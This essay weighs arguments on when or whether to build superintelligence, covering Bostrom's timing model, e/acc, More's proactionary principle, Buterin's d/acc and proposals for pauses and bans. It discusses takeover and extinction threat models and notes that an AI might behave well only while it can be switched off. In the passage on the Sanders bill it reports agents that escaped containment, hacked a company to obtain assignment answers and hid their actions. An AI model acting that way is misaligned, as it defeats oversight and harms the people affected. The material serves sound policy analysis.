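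Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that each part is worth working out separately. He had planned a second analysis based on the impersonal view, but left it for future work that he said "might never get done".

A rough version of the missing calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose again that launching now carries a 20 per cent risk, which falls by a tenth each year. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during the wait hardly matter, because other people will be born. The main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the best wait is about 29 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1 per cent. In Bostrom's model, the same initial risk and rate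 of decline give a wait of eight months and a risk at launch of 18.6 per cent.

#### What existing people want

Häggström also objects to measuring people's interests by the length and quality of their own lives. Many people alive now want humanity to continue after their deaths, so even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to include that preference.

Bostrom considered that people care about one another. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. He thought such concerns would roughly cancel out. In the online discussion he agreed that people also have preferences about the survival of humanity, but said they belonged in the analysis he had postponed. That is not a good reason to leave them out, because a living person's wish that the world should not end is as much an interest of that person as the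 wish to reach 200.

One commenter doubted that the wish is very strong, since people save little for distant generations, have fewer children and mostly argue about politics that affects themselves. But even a weak preference changes the result. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent and people can expect to live 774 years. By giving up a tenth of those years, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 per cent, which would halve the chance of extinction.

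#### Consent

Bostrom left out who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a prohibition, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He takes Bostrom's silence on the matter to imply that a favourable calculation is enough, and he rejects that assumption.

Bostrom replied to a similar comment that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to analyse the options. His analysis could likewise inform a choice about AI, whoever should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery has a weakness, because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have to undergo it when somebody else agrees to it. As Bostrom's own discussion of age and illness shows, a launch date that suits an 85-year-old may be bad for a child.

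A related objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, where he allows the risk of extinction to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. In the first model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second monstrous, and the first may be worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people also object to such unequal outcomes. Both answers rely on moral considerations that the model omits, and once we admit them, we cannot derive a policy from the calculation alone.

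#### How people will use the result

Some critics worry less about the calculation than about how readers will interpret it. Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim (here, that we should hurry) and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one (that we should hurry if only existing people mattered). He fears that policymakers will take the bold claim literally, and that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead.

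Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When a commenter predicted that people would quote it carelessly anyway, he agreed that this was plausible and said it was true of much of his work. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the abstract with its mention of the person-affecting stance, so readers could at least see the qualification. But the abstract opens with the unconditional comparison to surgery, which is much easier to remember.

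#### What happens if the launch succeeds or fails

The models also assume that failure means a quick death and that success gives everyone a longer life. Several commenters rejected one or both assumptions. An AI controlled by a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which some people might find worse than death. Treatments might also reach only the rich. If a tenth of the world's people could expect to live another 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit in the first model would fall from 97 per cent to 77. If failure could be worse than death, the limit would be lower still.

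#### Treating ageing without superintelligence

Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, rejects the premise that people must choose between superintelligence and death from ageing. He is answering the general argument and does not mention Bostrom's paper. He sees a third option, which is to treat ageing with biotechnology and existing kinds of AI. He thinks people who despair of this become more willing to gamble on superintelligence, so visible progress against ageing would also make AI development safer.

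Wood is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which is testing combinations of treatments on ordinary middle-aged mice that are 18 months old and would normally live to about 30 months. The foundation hopes to at least double their remaining lives, which he compares to giving 50-year-olds a life expectancy of 110 instead of 80. A first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their effects added up but fell short of the goal, and the foundation has begun a pilot for a second project with eight. Wood was asking readers to pay for this work, which gave him a reason to be optimistic. He acknowledges that success in mice might not carry over to people.

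Bostrom partly agrees with him. He told commenters that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, but that it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause late. He was more doubtful about cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He thought existing methods might already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

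Even modest medical progress would lengthen the best wait in his model. In one of Wood's scenarios, routine treatments make older people biologically ten years younger by 2040. If such treatments raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50, the best wait would increase from eight months to two and a half years, given a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. If medicine could give people 1,400 years without superintelligence, launching it could not lengthen their lives. The only remaining reason to take the risk would be that superintelligence might make those lives better, and people who expected to live for centuries could wait a long time for that.

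## Accelerationism and what it shares with the proactionary principle

Bostrom's case for haste depends on the extra years of life that people alive today might gain. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) also favour haste, but for reasons drawn from physics and economics. They want to speed up technological progress, above all in AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, his peers reacted with a mix of enthusiasm, criticism and bafflement. The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc, and others use it too. According to the subtitle of *The no-human future* (2026), an essay on the philosopher Nick Land, both terrorists and "tech bros" view accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon.

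### The founding argument of e/acc

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into disorder. The universe therefore favours whatever does this well, including living things, which copy themselves.
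2. Intelligence helps living things find resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way.
3. Capitalism moves resources to the organizations that use them best, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Regulators cannot do as well, because they lack information and rely on simple models of a chaotic system.
5. Regulation also reduces variety, and a population with less variety adapts more slowly.
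6. People should therefore let markets find the uses of new technologies, and try to speed the process up.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord call going along with this physical tendency following the "will of the universe". But the fact that physics tends toward an outcome is not a reason to want it. One reader of their post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients ought to return to the soil.

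The fourth and fifth steps do not depend on the physics. Max More had argued in the 1990s that no group of experts can control a whole society, and many economists would agree. The fifth step relies on biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within a population. Selection produces this rise by discarding failures. If a hundred companies try a hundred designs and ninety go bankrupt, everyone else can copy the ten that succeeded. But there is only one humanity, and if a single failure can destroy it, variety is dangerous because each new design adds to the total risk.

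### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen discussed these ideas with the founders of e/acc in March 2023, in a conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and, as 404 Media reported, that impeding AI is "a form of murder". He also listed ideas he called enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have had a powerful argument without this list.

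The list includes the precautionary principle, existential risk and "risk management". Andreessen claimed that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the spread of civilian nuclear power, and called it deeply immoral. His history is wrong, since the principle grew out of European environmental policy more generally. His case about the consequences is stronger, because closing nuclear power stations can lead to deaths, as the study of Japan after Fukushima suggests.

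The charge of murder covers only the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented. By the same reasoning, someone who releases a lethal AI is responsible for the deaths it causes. More's principle requires decision makers to estimate both sets of deaths. Andreessen leaves the largest possible loss out of the comparison by classing existential risk as a bad idea.

### Point by point

| | More's principle | Founding post of e/acc | Andreessen's manifesto |
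|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption for innovation | Yes, but opponents can overcome it with evidence | Yes, because markets adapt better than planners | Yes, because delay costs lives |
| Weighing of costs | Compare the costs of going ahead and of holding back | Doubts that planners can foresee the effects of their rules | Counts the deaths that delay causes |
| Proportionate measures | Allowed when harm is probable and severe | Gives no procedure for choosing any | Attacks regulatory capture and proposes no safeguards |
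| Human survival | Gives priority to human life and health | Wants intelligence to spread, biological or not | Wants a much larger human population |

All three share a presumption in favour of innovation. The clearest difference is that More allows that presumption to be overcome. In the pesticide example, his agency forbids spraying during flowering because the ban saves fruit growers an expected 9 million dollars a year and costs farmers 6 million. If the agency left the decision to the market, farmers would spray, since they would gain the 6 million and the fruit growers would bear the loss. A court might make the farmers pay for the damage, but Beff Jezos and bayeslord do not discuss liability. They also have no equivalent of More's forecasts and review panels, the kind of risk management Andreessen dismissed.

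They differ from More on human survival too. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and that consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), a critical essay in Palladium, concludes that e/acc aims to accelerate humanity's replacement and extinction. The founding post does not go that far, because people might move into machines themselves by uploading their minds. But it gives no reason to object if machines replace us instead. Its only assurance is that evolution would favor conscious machines over unconscious ones, which, even if true, protects consciousness in general and not anyone now alive.

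More cares about particular people and wants them to live longer. In a January 2026 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, he stressed the risk of not using advanced AI while people are dying of ageing. Other transhumanists are closer to e/acc. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on that debate by a transhumanist who calls himself "hardline pro-AI", argues that the future belongs to superintelligence and that we should treat AIs as our "mind children". It also describes some misalignment between minds as healthy, since people who disagree drive progress. This is true among people of roughly equal power, who can usually stop one another from doing the worst, but it is much less reassuring when applied to a machine that nobody can stop.

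### Influence and resemblance

There is little evidence that e/acc's founders took their ideas from More. In the March 2023 conversation, Beff Jezos mentioned an earlier "posthumanist/transhumanist bent" and said that he and bayeslord had bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety. Their founding post cites the physicist Jeremy England and acknowledges Land, who had also treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. The post does not name More, and criticizes transhumanism as too attached to the human form.

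The connection between e/acc and Andreessen is much better documented. He talked to e/acc's founders and included both in a list of "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto.

The same list leaves out More but includes Kurzweil, as well as Kevin Kelly, who had adapted the proactionary principle. Kelly may therefore be an indirect link between More and Andreessen, though his presence on a long list does not show which of his ideas Andreessen used.

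Max More published an essay on e/acc in October 2024. In a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that e/acc had "unacknowledged roots" in extropian transhumanism. He thought e/acc's founders had misdescribed transhumanism, and he criticized their call to follow the will of the universe, but he judged e/acc "more right than wrong". He also outlined his own variant, "long/acc", which centres on extending life.

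Giulio Prisco, a veteran of the extropian mailing lists, wrote in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc is about everything the lists used to discuss. He recognized his own ideas in e/acc, but its founders may not have gotten them from the lists, since libertarians who are enthusiastic about technology could easily reach similar conclusions on their own.

Some critics group these movements together. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the label "TESCREAL" for a set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and extropianism. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argued that on a five-foot-wide map of ideologies, e/acc and effective altruism would be about an inch apart. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the label is informative. Torres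 has a point about the distant future, since both movements hope that intelligence will spread through space. But people who share that hope can still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

### More's exchange with Wood

More applied his principle to AI in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" (2023), where he asked people who fear AI to consider how much they could gain from it. Wood made three objections in *The rise of AI* (2023), and More replied three days later.

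Wood first objected that More seemed to offer only two choices, stopping AI or hurrying towards its benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or plunging in. More answered that he had never advocated speed without safety measures. The last part of his essay lists measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and he wanted to hold the creators and users of AI liable for harm. He pointed out that someone who wanted speed regardless of the harm would exempt AI companies from liability.

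#### Whether to multiply or add

Wood's second objection concerned how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for one. The AI must have real intelligence, be agentic (able to pursue goals by itself), be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If all eight are necessary, we multiply their probabilities, and the result is usually small. Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways. Somebody might hack it, its design might be flawed, or it might interact badly with other AIs. He argued that we should therefore add the probabilities of the different ways, which gives a larger number.

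The probability that all eight conditions hold depends heavily on the probability assigned to each. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance, the combined probability is 0.4 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 43 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, however, since an AI that improves itself is likely to be harder to control. If the first condition has a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is about 10 per cent.

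Simple addition overstates the risk because it double-counts cases where two things go wrong together. Five independent routes to disaster at 5 per cent each add up to 25 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 22.6 per cent. Wood's account also requires some multiplication, since he expected a catastrophe to come from two or more adverse developments in combination. If there are four such developments, each with an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 59 per cent, but the chance of at least two is only 18 per cent.

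The correct method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combine the routes. If there were ten independent routes, each as unlikely as Krishnan's when every condition has a 50 per cent chance, the combined probability would be about 3.8 per cent instead of 0.4. In the first version of the medical-machines example, the regulator who wanted the fewest expected deaths would allow the machines at 0.4 per cent and forbid them at 3.8.

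More conceded much of this. He had been uneasy about multiplying, and said he had ended up presenting his list as obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought multiplication mostly suited the scenario he was addressing, in which an AI itself dooms humanity, but agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of dangers. That division is sensible, but a government has to prepare for the full range and so needs to add.

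#### Harm and ruin

More had written that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error, and blocks every innovation until somebody proves it safe. Wood's third objection was that regulation need not work this way. He would let people make mistakes and learn from them where a failure would be local and cause only "harm", but he wanted much more investigation beforehand where it could be global and cause "ruin". Taleb and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but Wood concluded that developers should proceed responsibly, not that governments should forbid every risk of ruin.

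More left open whether ruin needs a different rule, replying that the point required a longer discussion, and turned to who would do the regulating. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought such agencies, like the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, practically always produce harmful regulation. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. He preferred to rely instead on existing law on liability and product recalls, property and contract law, and insurance.

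Insurance answers part of Wood's objection because it can work before any harm occurs. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect an AI system and charge more for a dangerous one. But an insurer can lose only what it owns. Suppose it has 10 billion dollars and covers a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 billion, but the insurer's own expected loss is at most 100 million, a thousandth of that. Its premium will therefore reflect only a small part of the danger. Recalls are limited too, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty car but not an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

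More's worry about regulators is reasonable, and Wood did not explain how to prevent regulatory capture. The worry is a reason to design the agency carefully, or to limit its powers to the few systems that could cause ruin, but liability would still fail where nobody could pay the damages.

### More's brakes and the pace of AI research

More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025. The singularity here means a sudden and overwhelming change caused by superintelligence. He expected a surge of progress instead, because companies, laws and habits change slowly, as they did when electricity and personal computers arrived. He also doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence, since thinking faster is not the same as understanding intelligence better.

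He published a sequel that August. A reader commented that American productivity had grown by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020, or roughly 2.1 and 1.7 per cent a year. More appears to have replied, agreeing that there was no trend towards faster growth and "no sign" so far of AI changing this. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More also doubted that the technology behind current language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future.

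Recent advances in AI have moved Prisco the other way, making him far more optimistic about rapid progress. Both could be partly right. Hospitals and factories may adopt AI as slowly as More expected, but the obstacles to adoption he describes do not necessarily slow research, because a laboratory can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

This matters for the proactionary principle because learning from experience takes time. In the pesticide example, the agency reviews its decision after three years. If AI began to improve twice as fast, three years would bring as much progress as six did before. Courts and insurers would have the same difficulty because they learn from past accidents.

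Slow adoption can also reduce the delay that precaution causes. If a hospital needs three years to reorganize around a new AI system, a two-year safety review during that time may add little to its patients' wait. More's point about slow adoption therefore weakens his own complaint about the burden of regulation, at least where people can prepare during the review.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen in "My Techno-Optimism" (November 2023). He agreed that technology is mostly good and that delaying it does harm, but thought AI needed special care because it could displace humans as the most capable species. He proposed *d/acc*, which would selectively accelerate defensive and decentralizing technologies. The proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin worried more than Bostrom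 about who would direct development.

His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. These defences can work even if nobody knows who the attacker is. If each person infected with an engineered virus would infect 1.5 others, and better ventilation prevents 40 per cent of infections, the figure falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each would infect three others, the same ventilation reduces the figure only to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. Defence can therefore turn a catastrophe into a minor incident, but only if the attack is not too strong.

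Buterin also distrusted plans to put one organization in charge of AI. He ran nine Twitter polls that asked whether people would rather see a single group monopolize advanced AI or see it delayed by a decade for everyone. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine. They are not typical of the public, but most of them do not oppose technology, so the result suggests that some enthusiasts fear concentrated power more than delay.

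Better ventilation would not stop a superintelligence, however, and the defences may not be ready in time. Buterin addressed this problem in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025). He first proposed liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over while doing serious harm. This would give companies a reason to secure poorly protected data centres. If liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour one company or country.

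More and Buterin both rely on liability, but Buterin did more to prepare for its failure. The switch he proposed would need international agreement and control over chip production, which accelerationists would see as the beginning of central control. Its all-or-nothing design reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide when to use the switch.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take another intermediate position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to adapt to new technology. They also argue that benchmark scores are a poor measure of how useful AI is in real work.

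Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption is similar to More's, and like him they doubt that AI will bring a sudden break. But More relied on liability and insurance, while they advise governments mainly to build resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. For example, a water company might keep manual controls in case an attacker disables its computers, and a hospital might keep spare capacity for an epidemic.

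People can support resilience without agreeing about superintelligence. Manual controls, for example, are useful against an ordinary hacker as well as a rogue AI. Resilience also requires much less control over developers than a ban does. But recovery is possible only if enough people and institutions survive, so resilience protects best against what Wood called harm. It protects against ruin only when it stops a disaster from growing that large.

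The positions would restrict different things:

| Position | What it would restrict |
|---|---|
| e/acc | Nothing in advance |
| More | Harmful uses, through liability and insurance, with other limits where harm is probable and severe |
| Buterin | Harmful uses, through liability, and if that fails, industrial computing power for a year or two |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little of AI development itself, since they would rather prepare society to withstand harm |

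Suppose a company is about to train a system that might escape its control. Liability could make the company more careful, and resilience could limit the damage from a partial failure. More's principle would allow a government to stop the training if it judged the danger probable enough, but More provided no mechanism for doing so. Buterin's switch could stop the training if governments had agreed to install it in advance.

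## Calls to pause or ban advanced AI as precautionary positions

Some people want a general pause or ban on advanced AI, without waiting for a particular system to look dangerous. One of the best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible in the late 1990s, when he was active on the same Extropians mailing list as More.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky describes growing up with a strong distrust of caution. His father used to say that under today's rules, governments would have banned the car to protect saddle makers. Yudkowsky came to assume that anyone who mentioned the risks of technology either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate it out of existence.

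In 2008 he still thought there was evidence for this attitude. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones, or 4 to 24 times as many.

Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether people could easily defend themselves against weapons made with nanotechnology. Some of his fellow enthusiasts proposed unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. He realized for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake, but his plans hardly changed. He already wanted to build AI quickly, and now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom published much the same argument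 in 2002. Yudkowsky later thought that he had merely found a new reason for an old plan, a criticism of how he reached the conclusion rather than of the argument itself.

Yudkowsky changed his plans in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls concluding that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone. He had once had careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge, but he came to think they had persuaded him only because he did not know how an AI could go wrong, and so could not estimate how much harm a mistake would do. He decided that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

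This is strong precaution, close to the form More attacked two years later, but Yudkowsky applied it to only one technology. He did not extend it to drugs, and in December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organizations working on enhancing human intelligence.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote that he expected making AI safe to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a developer who put safety first would probably lose the race. Every later proposal has had to face this difficulty. Another reader answered Legg that there is no point in being first to build an AI that destroys everything. Both were right, because a developer who stops does no harm but does not protect anyone from the developers who carry on. Yudkowsky's rule therefore works only if everyone follows it, which is why he now wants a treaty.

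### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no laboratory paused. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause was a conditional delay, meaning restraint that ends on a set date or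 when a task is complete, but the standard for what came afterwards was strong precaution.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Their conclusion is much more restrictive than the letter's, but their argument is hardly precautionary, because precaution is for harms that nobody has established. If extinction is nearly certain, a regulator who simply counts expected deaths will forbid the technology without needing a precautionary principle.

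A precautionary version of the case starts from a lower probability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. They add that governments take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

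A 10 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths. A risk 200 times less likely that would kill a million times fewer people means four. But this comparison counts only the harms. Strict rules for a nuclear power station cost some money, whereas Bostrom and More think that going without superintelligence could deprive everyone now alive of many years of life. In Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only existing people, launching at a 10 per cent risk is far better than never launching. The 10 per cent figure alone therefore does not settle whether to launch, though it is a strong argument against doing so for anyone who also cares about future generations.

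The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. This is strong precaution, because the prohibition stays in place unless its opponents can show that both conditions hold. The second condition is independent of safety, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain illegal if most people did not want it. This partly answers Häggström's complaint that Bostrom ignored consent.

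#### The draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition might look like. Its central limit would bar developers from using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring, and training with fewer than 10^22 would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another one like it, but people could keep using the existing one.

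A limit on computation is not enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The drafters use an estimate that the number of operations required falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. This is relinquishment in Joy's sense, since it limits the pursuit of knowledge. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would still allow and even encourage AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

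Like Bostrom's limits on assemblers, the draft is stricter than the Wingspread Statement in one respect. A company that wanted to exceed 10^24 operations could not earn an exemption by proving its own model safe, because the restrictions could only be lifted for everyone at once. The drafters suggest several conditions for lifting them, including years of success in alignment research (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

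#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, the American legislators Sanders and Casar proposed both a pause and a ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of their bill. The pause would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

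The bill defines superintelligence broadly, as any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Scher and colleagues would call a system that only matches humans artificial general intelligence, and they reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is substantially smarter than people at everything. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the permanent ban might apply to systems far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky fears. A second part of the definition is closer to his concern, as it covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

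Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of AI agents. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it would satisfy anyone who requires a plausible mechanism before taking precautions.

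| Proposal | What triggers restraint | Who must show what | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers must show that later systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt | At least six months, used to write shared safety rules |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any attempt at superintelligence with methods like today's | Anyone who wants to build it must show that they know how to control it | A far better understanding of AI |
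| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Those who want to lift the ban must show that it is safe and that the public agrees | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, or research towards superintelligence | The same, to the satisfaction of the governments in charge | Those governments agree to lift it |
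| Ban in the bill by Sanders and Casar, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people broadly, or could disempower them | No showing of safety is enough | Only a new law |
| Pause in the same bill | Advanced AI development | The regulator must have rules and a review process | The regulator is ready |

The letter and the pause in the 2026 bill are conditional delays. The Statement and the draft agreement are strongly precautionary but allow their restrictions to be lifted, unlike the permanent ban.

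Governments could also prepare to stop AI without stopping it yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish a *halt* from an *off switch*, meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would make a halt possible. They want both, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to. An off switch resembles the "option" that Sunstein recommended buying against irreversible harm, and a supporter of More's principle could consistently accept it. However, monitoring every large collection of AI chips costs money and gives somebody power, even if nobody ever uses the switch.

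### Whether international law already requires restraint

All these proposals would create new rules, but Druzin and colleagues think international law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction. That claim depends largely on whether the precautionary principle requires states to act under uncertainty or only permits them to.

Druzin and colleagues' best evidence for a duty is a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It held that states must take appropriate measures to prevent damage by the seabed contractors they sponsor, even when the science is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle when it ruled that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public about them. Druzin and colleagues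 also recall the small island states that demanded action on climate change in 1991. Vanuatu's ambassador told the negotiators that these states could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us", and the same reasoning applies to any danger that leaves no survivors.

In 2006, however, a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. At least one legal scholar thinks precaution applies only to the environment under general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to carry that burden because developers have the relevant information, but they concede that the reversal does not yet have enough international support.

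Even if states have this legal duty, it only requires them to be diligent and to cooperate with each other. A government could probably fulfil it by assessing the risk seriously, licensing the largest models and sharing what it learned. The legal argument therefore supports something like the Rio Declaration for AI much more than it supports a ban.

### Whether anyone could show that AI is safe

The magazine *Reason* objected in 2023 that nobody can show in advance that an AI is safe. More had earlier made the same objection to strong precaution. A pause that lasts until safety is proven would never end, because people learn how a technology behaves mainly by using it.

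Ordinary testing shows how demanding the standard is. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred trials, engineers need about 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99^300 is roughly 5 per cent). They can easily run that many on a brake or a translation program. With a superintelligence, the first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. A system that behaves well while people can still switch it off may also behave differently once they cannot, in which case 300 trials without a failure would be little evidence that it is safe.

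Supporters and critics of a pause can agree on all of this, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Scher and colleagues argue that the limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Their conditions include a track record and a consensus but not proof, which is closer to how engineers come to trust a new type of aircraft.

It would be hard to build a track record during the halt. Researchers could study existing models and train small ones with approved methods, but the drafters expect the hardest problems to appear only in much more capable systems. Success with weak models may therefore never convince anyone about strong ones. Another of the drafters' conditions, a single, internationally monitored project that would proceed with due caution, would help because the project could take small steps and stop after a bad result. But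 the last part of the evidence would still have to come from building the technology, so the treaty could not end without somebody accepting some risk.

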